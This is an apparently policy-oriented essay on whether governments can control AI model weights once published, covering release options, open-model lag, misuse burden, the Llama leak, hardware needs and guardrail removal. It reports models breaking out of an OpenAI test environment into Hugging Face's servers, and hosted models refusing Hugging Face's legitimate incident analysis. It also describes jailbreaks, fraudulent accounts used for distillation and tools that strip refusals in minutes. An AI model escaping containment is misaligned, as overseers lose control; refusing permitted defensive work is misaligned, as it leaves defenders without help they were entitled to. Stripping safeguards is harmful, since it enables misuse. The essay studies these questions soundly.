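# Can governments control AI model weights and technical details once they are published?

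## What is published when an AI model is released

AI developers release models in two main ways. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on servers they control, and users reach these hosted models only through an app or a programming interface. Other developers, most of them now Chinese, publish open-weight models, which are files that anyone may download from the internet. A company can cut off a user's access to a hosted model but not to an open-weight one, because anyone with the file can run it without the company.

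Releasing an AI model is a commercial choice, but it concerns governments because models can be misused. A model that helps a programmer repair software can also help someone break into it, and officials worry that models could help people develop biological weapons. What a state can do about such misuse depends a good deal on what the developer has made available, and people use the word "release" for several different acts.

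### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model is a very long calculation. Software splits the user's text into small pieces called tokens and converts them to numbers. Layer by layer, it multiplies and adds those numbers with a large set of fixed numbers, called weights or parameters, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights start out random. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, stressed in a 2024 report on open models that data, architecture and training procedure matter too. But the weights contain the result of training, and they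 can be stored in a file.

Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, but the hardware needed varies enormously. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The easiest way to run it is on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for serving models. These are data-centre chips, though users can rent them from a cloud company. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that roughly three quarters of all downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, some of which run on a laptop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to fit on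 a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models of the day within a year or less.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It starts from the existing weights and applies the same training procedure to a much smaller set of new examples. The model keeps most of its earlier abilities but shifts towards the new examples. NTIA's examples include adapting a model to a language or culture that the original training text had neglected. Fine-tuning typically takes far less skill, money and compute (chips and machine time) than training from scratch, and NTIA expected that gap to keep widening. It can also weaken a model's safeguards, which are anything that makes a model refuse a harmful request or makes a service block one. Some developers that host their models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the weights on their own machines and can inspect the examples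 or decline the job.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, then trains a weaker model on the question-answer pairs so that it learns to imitate the stronger one. This does not require the stronger model's weights, so a developer can copy part of a hosted model's capability even if its weights stay private. The host can detect and close an account that asks an implausible number of questions, but this does not work for open-weight models, which people can run without an account. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the leading American companies sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers.

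### Degrees of release

A developer can keep a model on its own servers, release it with everything needed to rebuild it, or do something in between. The table orders these options by how much outsiders receive.

| Degree of release | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still see | What it can still change | What it can still switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers, through an app or interface | Requests, answers and accounts | The model and its safeguards, for everyone at once | Any account, or the whole model |
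| Access for selected users | Hosted access, or a copy of the weights, for people the developer has vetted | The same as a host, or only what recipients report if they hold the weights | The hosted version; not a recipient's copy | Hosted accounts; for copies it can only demand deletion |
| Open weights | The weights, usually with documentation and a licence | Download counts and whatever users choose to publish | Future versions only | Its own service and download page |
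| Full release | Weights, training data and training code | As with open weights | As with open weights | As with open weights |

A developer that hosts its model can spot and interrupt misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). These powers give the host a chance to react, but none is complete. Users trick hosted models into answering forbidden questions, often with instructions they found online, and a host that sees a request may not know what the user will do with the answer.

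Selective access can take two forms. A developer may give a few organisations access to a hosted model first and add more later, which NTIA calls staged release. The delay gives researchers time to find problems, and the developer can stop at any stage. Alternatively, the developer may give the weights to vetted researchers. Control then depends on contracts and on every recipient's computer security, so one careless recipient can end it.

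Publishing the weights puts nearly all of this beyond the developer's control. To test GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, evaluators at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says they sent no queries to Z.ai's service. A malicious user can do the same without Z.ai seeing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are out, and that a corrected version helps only if downstream users choose to install it.

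The developer still sets the licence terms, which can be strict. Moonshot, for example, requires large companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to reach a separate agreement with it. Such terms probably work on firms with revenue to lose and a legal department, but they work less well on others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models although Meta's licence forbade it.

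Full release adds the training data and the code to the weights. "Open source" traditionally implies all three, and many researchers object when companies use the phrase for weights alone because, as Özcan and colleagues note, nobody can reproduce the model from scratch without the data and code. These additions greatly help outside scientists who want to check how a model came to behave as it does, but they help someone who wants to misuse the model much less, since the weights are already enough to run it and fine-tune it.

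### Technical details, and copies nobody meant to publish

Weights can also be published separately from technical details, which are the methods, code, findings and measurements that help others build or use a capability without having the model. Moonshot published both for Kimi K3. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot released a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure alongside the weights. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* mentions two of the model's design ideas that Moonshot published as papers with code.

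Developers can release weights and technical details separately. A company that offers its model only as a hosted service may still publish a paper on how it trained the model, and a company that releases weights may withhold its data and many of its methods. Someone with the weights can run the model once they have the hardware, while someone with only the paper has to find the data, engineers and compute for a training run. For a leading model, almost no one except companies and states can do that. But a method can also improve many later models, and a reader can learn it without downloading anything.

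Publication differs from theft and leaks, even when the file is identical. A developer chooses to publish and could instead test the model first, delay its release, or withhold it, so a rule about releases can affect that choice. Theft bypasses the developer's choice, and preventing it depends on how well the company guards its servers. A thief may also keep the copy private, so that only one criminal group or intelligence service gains the model. A leak can have effects closer to those of publication. In March 2023, Meta's first Llama model, which the company had offered to approved researchers, appeared online for anyone to download. Because Meta had not authorised those copies, it had better grounds for asking websites to remove them than a company that publishes on purpose, but the weights were already publicly available.

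### Who publishes open weights, and how far they trail

Chinese companies are the leading publishers of open models. Lambert and Brand counted about 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, against 723 million for American and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and other prominent Chinese publishers include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The main European publisher is Mistral, a French company whose early models led the field in 2023 and early 2024. Meta's Llama models then led until Qwen overtook them in September 2025. Google publishes the Gemma models and OpenAI the gpt-oss models, but both companies offer their strongest models only as hosted services. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that download counts are a crude measure, because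 automated software inflates them and a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts once. Chinese models also lead as the basis for new fine-tuned versions, with a share that had reached 70% by February 2026.

The best open-weight models are weaker than the best hosted ones, and several groups have tried to measure the gap in months. The broadest estimate comes from Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put the average lag since January at four months. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test was generous to the open model, which counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the reruns Epoch used to represent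 uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Even six may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune harder for the public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their best models, so Epoch cannot score them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that testers often run open models on private tests through outside hosting companies, and a poor setup there would make the models look worse than they are.

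AISI's figure of four to seven months covers only cyberattack skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the strongest hosted models from four months earlier. AISI also placed models in simulated networks to see how far each could carry an attack on its own. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In these simulations, GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model released just under seven months before it. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it rests on few simulations. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up.

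CAISI's tests of the same model found a fairly similar lag of about four months on cyber skills and six overall. Epoch's more recent estimate, from October 2026, puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber skills. That might mean the gap has grown again since the summer, or only that Epoch and AISI use different tests. AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the large jump that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

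For a government, the rough length of the lag matters more than the exact number. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can repair their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. On present evidence, it lasts between a few months and a year. After that, anyone with the hardware can have the capability, and the developer that published it can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Someone else then has to prevent misuse, if anyone does. The case for or against open release depends largely on who that is and whether they are able to do it.

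## The argument that open release shifts the burden of preventing misuse to government

One argument against publishing a model's weights holds that the job of preventing misuse then lands on government, and that government will do it badly. In full, it has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI capabilities can do grave harm, for example by helping someone break into a hospital's computers or make a dangerous virus.
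2. A developer that hosts a model can screen requests and cut off users who misuse it.
3. Publishing the weights ends that power.
4. Someone must still prevent the harm.
5. Only government is left with the duty and the authority to do so.
6. Government cannot do it well enough.
7. Developers should therefore not release such models.

Few people in the debate accept all seven statements, and some accept nearly all the premises but reject the conclusion.

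### Who holds which premises

The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and reports appeared that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement on the company's website. He worries that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may carry a higher risk because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. These views match the argument's first three premises. He also thinks a ban on business use would not reduce this risk, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

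But Amodei does not conclude that developers should keep such models private. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also ranks misuse second to the danger that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and he considers the publication of weights irrelevant to that danger. He used to sound more hostile to open release. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, recalls that Amodei told Congress three years earlier that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path".

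Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" in a list of observations on Kimi K3, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* reprints in full. That is close to claiming that government cannot prevent misuse, but Ball did not argue for it. He used the phrase in passing to explain why some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress like these models. He thought models as capable as K3 probably made the world slightly more dangerous, but that people would not notice the effect until some later model. In a follow-up, he wrote that publishing the most advanced models was becoming too dangerous for national security unless someone found a major technical fix, and added, "I don't think we're there yet". Ball therefore seems to accept most of the argument for future models but not for current ones.

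Ball's best-known phrase, "full AI communism", is about the burden of paying for AI models, which is a separate issue from whether the police can stop someone from misusing one. He thinks open models discourage investment in AI, and that if they dominated, the state would probably end up providing AI as public infrastructure. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, disputes this because private developers already supply open-source software that anyone may use. Ball also predicted that the Trump administration would scare regulated companies away from Chinese models with vague official warnings. Critics read this as a proposal, but he later said he was not recommending it, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

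Mowshowitz believes that open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, but he put the chance that people would regret the release of K3 at about 10%, and the chance that it was a serious mistake at about 2%. He opposed a US ban on Chinese models. In *Kimi K3*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, argued that governments cannot effectively ban digital products, especially for bad actors. He therefore accepts much of the sixth premise, but takes it as a reason to prepare for open models, because they will keep gaining capabilities regardless of the law.

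### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula helps to show how much these disagreements matter. Suppose people make A attempts a year to do serious harm with the help of a certain model. The developer blocks a share g of the attempts. Police, security teams and other defenders later stop a share d of those that remain. Each success causes a loss L. The expected harm is then

A × (1 − g) × (1 − d) × L.

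Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 attempts at misuse, with g = 0.9 and d = 0.5. The developer blocks 900 attempts, defenders stop 50 of the remaining 100, and 50 succeed. If the developer publishes the weights, g falls to 0, so all 1,000 attempts reach the defenders, who stop half, and 500 succeed. To get back to 50 successes, defenders would have to stop 950 attempts, nineteen times as many as before publication, so d would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.95.

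Suppose that 80% of the users the developer blocked switched to another open model that was just as useful to them. Of the 900 blocked attempts, 720 go ahead anyway and 180 end there, so the developer's real g was 0.18. Even before release, 820 attempts reached the defenders and 410 succeeded. Publishing the weights raises the number of successful attempts to 500, and defenders can cancel the increase by raising d to 0.59.

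| Invented case | Real g before release | Successes before release | Successes after release, if d stays at 0.5 | d needed to keep harm constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host blocks 90% and nobody switches | 0.90 | 50 | 500 | 0.95 |
| The host blocks only 50% and nobody switches | 0.50 | 250 | 500 | 0.75 |
| The host blocks 90%, but 80% of those blocked switch | 0.18 | 410 | 500 | 0.59 |

Government's task after release can therefore range from fairly modest to nearly hopeless, depending on how well the host was screening and what else attackers could use. The formula holds A fixed, but more people might try if they can get free copies without safeguards. It also treats all attempts as alike, although the most skilled attackers are probably both the hardest to block and the most damaging.

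The formula also shows that society can limit harm by reducing the loss from each successful attempt, which weakens the fourth premise a little. Halving that loss would lower the d needed in the first case from 0.95 to 0.90. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that a hacker broke into Romania's land registry, failed to extort money from the agency, and wiped its systems and backups. The country's property market came to a standstill. A backup that the hacker could not reach would presumably have made the same break-in much less damaging.

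### What a release adds to existing risk

In the first case the release adds 450 successful attacks, and in the last it adds 90. Researchers call this added harm the marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought the concept into the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They defined it as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They complained that people who disagreed about the dangers were often analysing different parts of the problem.

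*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step procedure for assessing the risk that an open release adds. The analyst specifies who might attack and how, then assesses the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then gathers evidence of what the release adds to that risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. If a study finds that a model will explain how to grow a pathogen, the analyst still needs to check whether a search engine would have helped as much and whether the person could get the materials.

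Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that earlier studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk of most of them. They thought this risk was low in some cases, such as the use of models to find software flaws automatically. That judgement dates from early 2024, well before AISI saw models carry an attack through much of a simulated network on their own. Even so, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

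Nobody seems to know what share of blocked users would switch. It probably depends on how the new model compares with the open models already available. If it is weaker than those, almost everyone who wants to misuse it has an alternative, and release adds little risk. If it is the first open model that can do something dangerous, attackers have no alternative, and the first row of the table is closer to the truth. Tse and colleagues use a similar comparison to decide how closely to examine a release. They want the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. But they warn that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm the model could do later.

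Judging releases one at a time can also obscure their combined risk. If two developers have equally dangerous models, each can say that its own release adds little because attackers could use the other's. If both publish, attackers gain a capability that neither developer accepts responsibility for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a related "boiling frog" effect, in which the baseline keeps shifting and total risk rises without anyone noticing. Low marginal risk gives a single developer good reason to think that withholding its model would achieve little, but this reasoning is weaker for a government, provided it can restrain both developers.

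### How much a host really prevents

The argument also depends on hosted safeguards working, and their record is mixed. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it received reports of a jailbreak, a way to trick a model past its safeguards. The jailbreak concerned Fable's restrictions on cyber tasks, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Customer screening can fail too. Stout notes that Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories wanted training data for distillation, but a criminal could presumably also open a false account.

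A developer can lose control of a model it has not offered to anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with safeguards switched off when the models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that an internal research model was the main driver of the intrusion. Keeping that model's weights private did not protect Hugging Face, but it left OpenAI able to shut the model down.

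Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software organisation Mozilla, objects more generally that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei has in mind were never customers. This seems too strong. The fraudulent accounts show that hostile users do sign up for hosted models, and they do so because the best models are often available nowhere else. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the more defensible claim that developers will always be able to apply stronger safety policies to closed-weight models than to open ones. So g is greater than zero for a hosted model, but nobody has shown that it is close to 0.9 for determined attackers.

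### Who else can carry the burden

Government was already doing part of this work before anyone published a language model. Uren describes the recent sentencing of two members of Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers, to five and a half years in prison each for breaking into Transport for London's network in 2024. The US Department of Justice links the group to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. The group's members were known for persuading company help desks to get them past login checks. No AI company could have blocked those phone calls, so dealing with such attacks was always up to the victims and the police.

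The case also shows a weakness of leaving misuse to the police, because the arrests came after the damage. In the formula, arrests do little to change d in the year of the attack, though they may reduce A in later years by imprisoning prolific attackers and deterring others. That delay might be tolerable for ransom demands, but much less so for an attack that could kill thousands of people before the first arrest.

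Private actors can also share the burden. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that people should answer for the choices they control. A model's developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A site such as Hugging Face controls which security checks it runs on uploaded files. A company that builds a product on the model decides what data and tools the product can reach, and whether a person must approve its actions. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to how governments regulate cars, where manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves an obviously drunk customer who then hurts someone.

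This is a good reply to the claim that only government is left to prevent harm, at least for accidents. Suppose a company's AI agent (a program that uses a model to take actions) deletes a customer's records. The company could have limited the agent's permissions, logged its actions and kept a way to undo them, whether or not the model was open. The reply works less well for deliberate attackers. Someone who runs downloaded weights on private machines can be the user, host and product builder at once, and will not add approval steps to restrain themselves. Kapoor and colleagues point out that cloud services that specialise in running particular models know which models their customers use and could help monitor that use. A careful attacker can avoid such services, although running the largest models without them is expensive.

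When someone deliberately misuses a model on private hardware, only the state and the potential victims are left to deal with it, and the victims often have to act first. In the July intrusion, Hugging Face's own systems detected the attack, and its staff removed the intruder, fixed the vulnerabilities and replaced stolen credentials. The company also reported the incident to law enforcement. The argument therefore overstates how much of the burden falls directly on government, but victims may be no better prepared than the state, and many have fewer resources than Hugging Face.

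### Whether openness favours attack or defence

Hugging Face used an open model to investigate an intrusion into its systems, and supporters of open weights have cited the case since. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in its data-processing system. The intruder collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of machines over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

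The security team wanted to use language models to read this log, reconstruct the order of events and list the stolen credentials. It first sent hosted models large amounts of real attack code from the log, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the team said it would usually take, and the credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

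David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, took this as proof that safeguards had impaired defence, and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said defenders needed the same capabilities as attackers and that open models were the fastest way to provide them. A security practitioner made a similar complaint to SC Media, saying he still used an older Claude model because the safeguards on newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

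The case is evidence that an open model can help a defender in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that the developer had to give the weights to everyone. A developer could instead offer vetted defenders a hosted model with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected security firms and researchers access to advanced cyber models. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But vetting may be too slow if a defender applies in the middle of an attack, and using a hosted model still requires the defender to send secrets outside its own systems. Stout adds that subscriptions are too expensive to protect billions of devices, and that cheap local models could check for fraudulent emails and review logs on many of them.

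An open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies released on 24 July makes the broader claim that openness could be a route to safety and security. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives one reason, which is that anyone can examine an open system, while only the company's own staff can see the inner workings of a closed one.

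Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccine development. A defender who finds a software flaw can sometimes repair it within hours and send the repair to millions of machines, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and then given to people one by one.

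This seems a strong reason not to generalise from the GLM-5.2 case, though Amodei presents it as a worry that tests should examine and does not claim to have shown that current models have such abilities. Such tests are scarce for open models. Mowshowitz was concerned that he saw no standard testing of open models for biological risks, and he found no sign that K3 had safeguards against biological misuse.

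In the formula, an open model might raise d by helping defenders, while also removing the host's block. If most blocked attackers had alternatives, d has to rise by only nine percentage points to make up for the lost block, which better defensive tools could plausibly achieve. If they had none, d must reach 0.95, and better log analysis seems unlikely to raise it that far. In biology, open models might barely raise d for years.

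### Who should bear the burden

Even if the job of preventing misuse falls to government, government may not be the right party to do it. Legal economists approach such questions with the concept of the cheapest cost avoider, from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take precautions that are worth their cost. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, he changed the question to which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A court that asks this question does not have to work out the right precaution itself.

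The host of a model is often well placed to prevent misuse. Stout makes this argument about companies that provide access to models, which can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. The developer of an open model knows more about it than almost anyone else, but is in a similar position only until it publishes the model. Afterwards, prevention depends on many software makers, laboratories, companies and police forces, each of which can stop only some of the attacks. Government may be left with the task because the easier opportunities to prevent misuse have passed.

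This does not prove that withholding a model is always the least burdensome precaution, because withholding it also gives up its benefits, which the seven-step argument omits. Kapoor and colleagues list more competition, easier scientific research and the ability to use a model without sending private data to another company. If attackers could switch to an equivalent model, society would lose those benefits and prevent little harm. Buytaert would therefore let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving publication to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, although he expected one to do so eventually.

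Courts could in principle put the cost on the right party through tort law, under which people sue for harm. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024) predicts that the law will probably make developers liable where they are better able to avoid a problem. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sees an advantage in tort law because a general duty to take reasonable care can cover dangers that no legislator has thought of. The private-governance framework from 2025, by contrast, considers tort liability unsuitable for developers of the most advanced models, and warns that judges and juries without particular expertise would end up writing the first real standards.

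Liability has a more practical problem, because many of the leading open-weight developers are in China. Moonshot may well have been the cheapest cost avoider for any misuse of K3, but an American or European victim would probably struggle to make it pay. Mowshowitz presumes that neither California nor the European Union will enforce its AI rules against the company for now. The argument's conclusion, that developers should not release such models, faces the same difficulty. A government too weak to police copies may also be unable to stop a foreign company from publishing the weights, so the most important developers could ignore that conclusion.

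The argument is therefore strongest when a model has a seriously dangerous capability that no other open model has, and its developer is open to persuasion or within a government's reach. The developer's decision whether to publish would then be the last easy opportunity to prevent the harm, provided that nobody can recall the weights afterwards or build lasting safeguards into them.

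## Why released weights cannot be recalled or kept safe

People who call the publication of weights irreversible may mean that nobody can get the copies back, that a model's safeguards do not last, or that the model can become more capable after release. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a developer trained a model whose safeguards nobody could remove, it still could not delete the copies, but it would have much less reason to want to.

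### What takedown requests achieved

The best-known attempt to recall weights followed the leak of Meta's first Llama model in 2023. Meta began taking requests from researchers on 24 February, and a week later a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to others, so every download can become a new source, and nobody can stop the sharing by shutting down one central server.

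Users soon put copies on ordinary websites too, and Meta asked those sites to remove them. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a project called llama-dl. Meta alleged that most or all of the duplicates other users had made of the project also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. Eleven days later, someone disputed the claim in a counter-notice (GitHub, 2023). Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice and then restores the material unless the copyright owner has sued. A company that wants to keep a disputed copy offline may therefore have to go to court.

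The notices probably made the model harder to find for people who were only curious. They did not remove the BitTorrent copies or the files already on people's disks, which nobody could count. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that 4chan members claimed to be running Llama on their own machines. Meta did not deny the leak and said it would keep sharing models with researchers. That June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained to the company in the *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023) that the full model had become available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight". MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes them as writing that open models "will always be available to bad actors" once a company has released them.

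Deleting a model within hours of its release can still be too late to recall it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

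### Copying is cheap, but running a large model is not

A copy is only useful to someone who can run it, and the largest models are hard to run. The memory needed to hold Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights depends on how many bits (zeros and ones) the file uses for each weight. Developers have commonly used 16 bits, but they can round the weights to fewer bits to save memory. Kimi K3's model card lists a 4-bit format and, according to the card, Moonshot accounted for the rounding during training. The 4-bit file is therefore the version Moonshot intended people to use, and users do not have to shrink it themselves.

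At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Willison reported a slightly larger download of 1.56 terabytes, presumably because the format also stores scaling factors and Moonshot kept some parts of the model at higher precision. The file fits on a single two-terabyte disk, and a connection of one gigabit per second can download it in about three and a half hours.

To run the model at a useful speed, the user has to hold the weights in the fast memory attached to the chips. Many data-centre chips have 80 gigabytes of it, so 1.4 terabytes would need 18 chips. The actual file would need 20, and the text that the model is working on takes up more memory. Newer chips hold more, so eight of Nvidia's B300s are enough. The technology site Noqta quotes Moonshot as recommending 64 or more chips, which is advice for companies that run the model as a service. A single attacker could manage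 with far fewer.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 at 16 bits | 16 | 5.6 TB | 70 |
| Kimi K3 at the released precision | 4 | 1.4 TB | 18 |
| Kimi K3 after further compression | 2.5 | 0.88 TB | 11 |
| Largest Llama of 2023 (65 billion weights) | 16 | 130 GB | 2 |
| Smallest Llama of 2023 (7 billion weights) | 16 | 14 GB | 1 |
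| Smallest Llama after compression | 4 | 3.5 GB | 1, or an ordinary laptop |

Someone without the chips could leave the weights on a disk and read them as needed. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, but it may use different ones for the next. At 4 bits each, 104 billion weights come to 52 gigabytes. A fast consumer disk reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take roughly seven seconds and an answer of 1,000 tokens about two hours. A patient person might accept that for a few questions, but it would be far too slow for an automated cyberattack, in which a model may have to write millions of tokens while defenders respond.

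Kimi K3 therefore costs little to copy but a lot to run well, which is why some proposals for controlling open models focus on chips. But the hardware needed to run a model shrinks after release. An outside developer has already posted *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version compressed to 2.5 bits per weight, on Hugging Face. Such compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but it cuts the number of 80-gigabyte chips needed from 18 to 11.

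Hardware limits the use of small models much less. Within days of the Llama leak, one user had loaded the 7-billion-weight version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. An expensive gaming card can have that much. If Epoch AI is right that models for consumer cards catch up with the best models of the day within about a year, hardware mostly delays access to any particular capability.

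### Safeguards that users can remove

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the separate programs that a host uses to screen requests and answers. The remaining safeguard is the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but these depend on the weights, which the user can edit.

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how much protection these refusals give. The newspaper removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, using a publicly available program and no specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article. The altered model answered questions the original had refused. Altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, and a version of Google's Gemma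 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

The program's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which other users had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Nobody seems to have checked these figures independently, but users can download a ready-made altered model instead of spending the ten minutes to make one. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) also reports that removing guardrails used to take time and expertise and had become much easier in recent months.

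The test is good evidence that the models stopped refusing, but weaker evidence of danger, because the article does not establish that the answers were correct or that they told a would-be attacker more than a search engine could. The guardrails may also have been only partly effective before they were removed. In a pilot study described in a July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, almost a third of responses from AI models gave meaningful help with preparing terrorism while the guardrails were still in place. According to the commentary, users can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model. Google told the Financial Times that this was a known challenge for all open models.

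### Attempts to build safeguards that last

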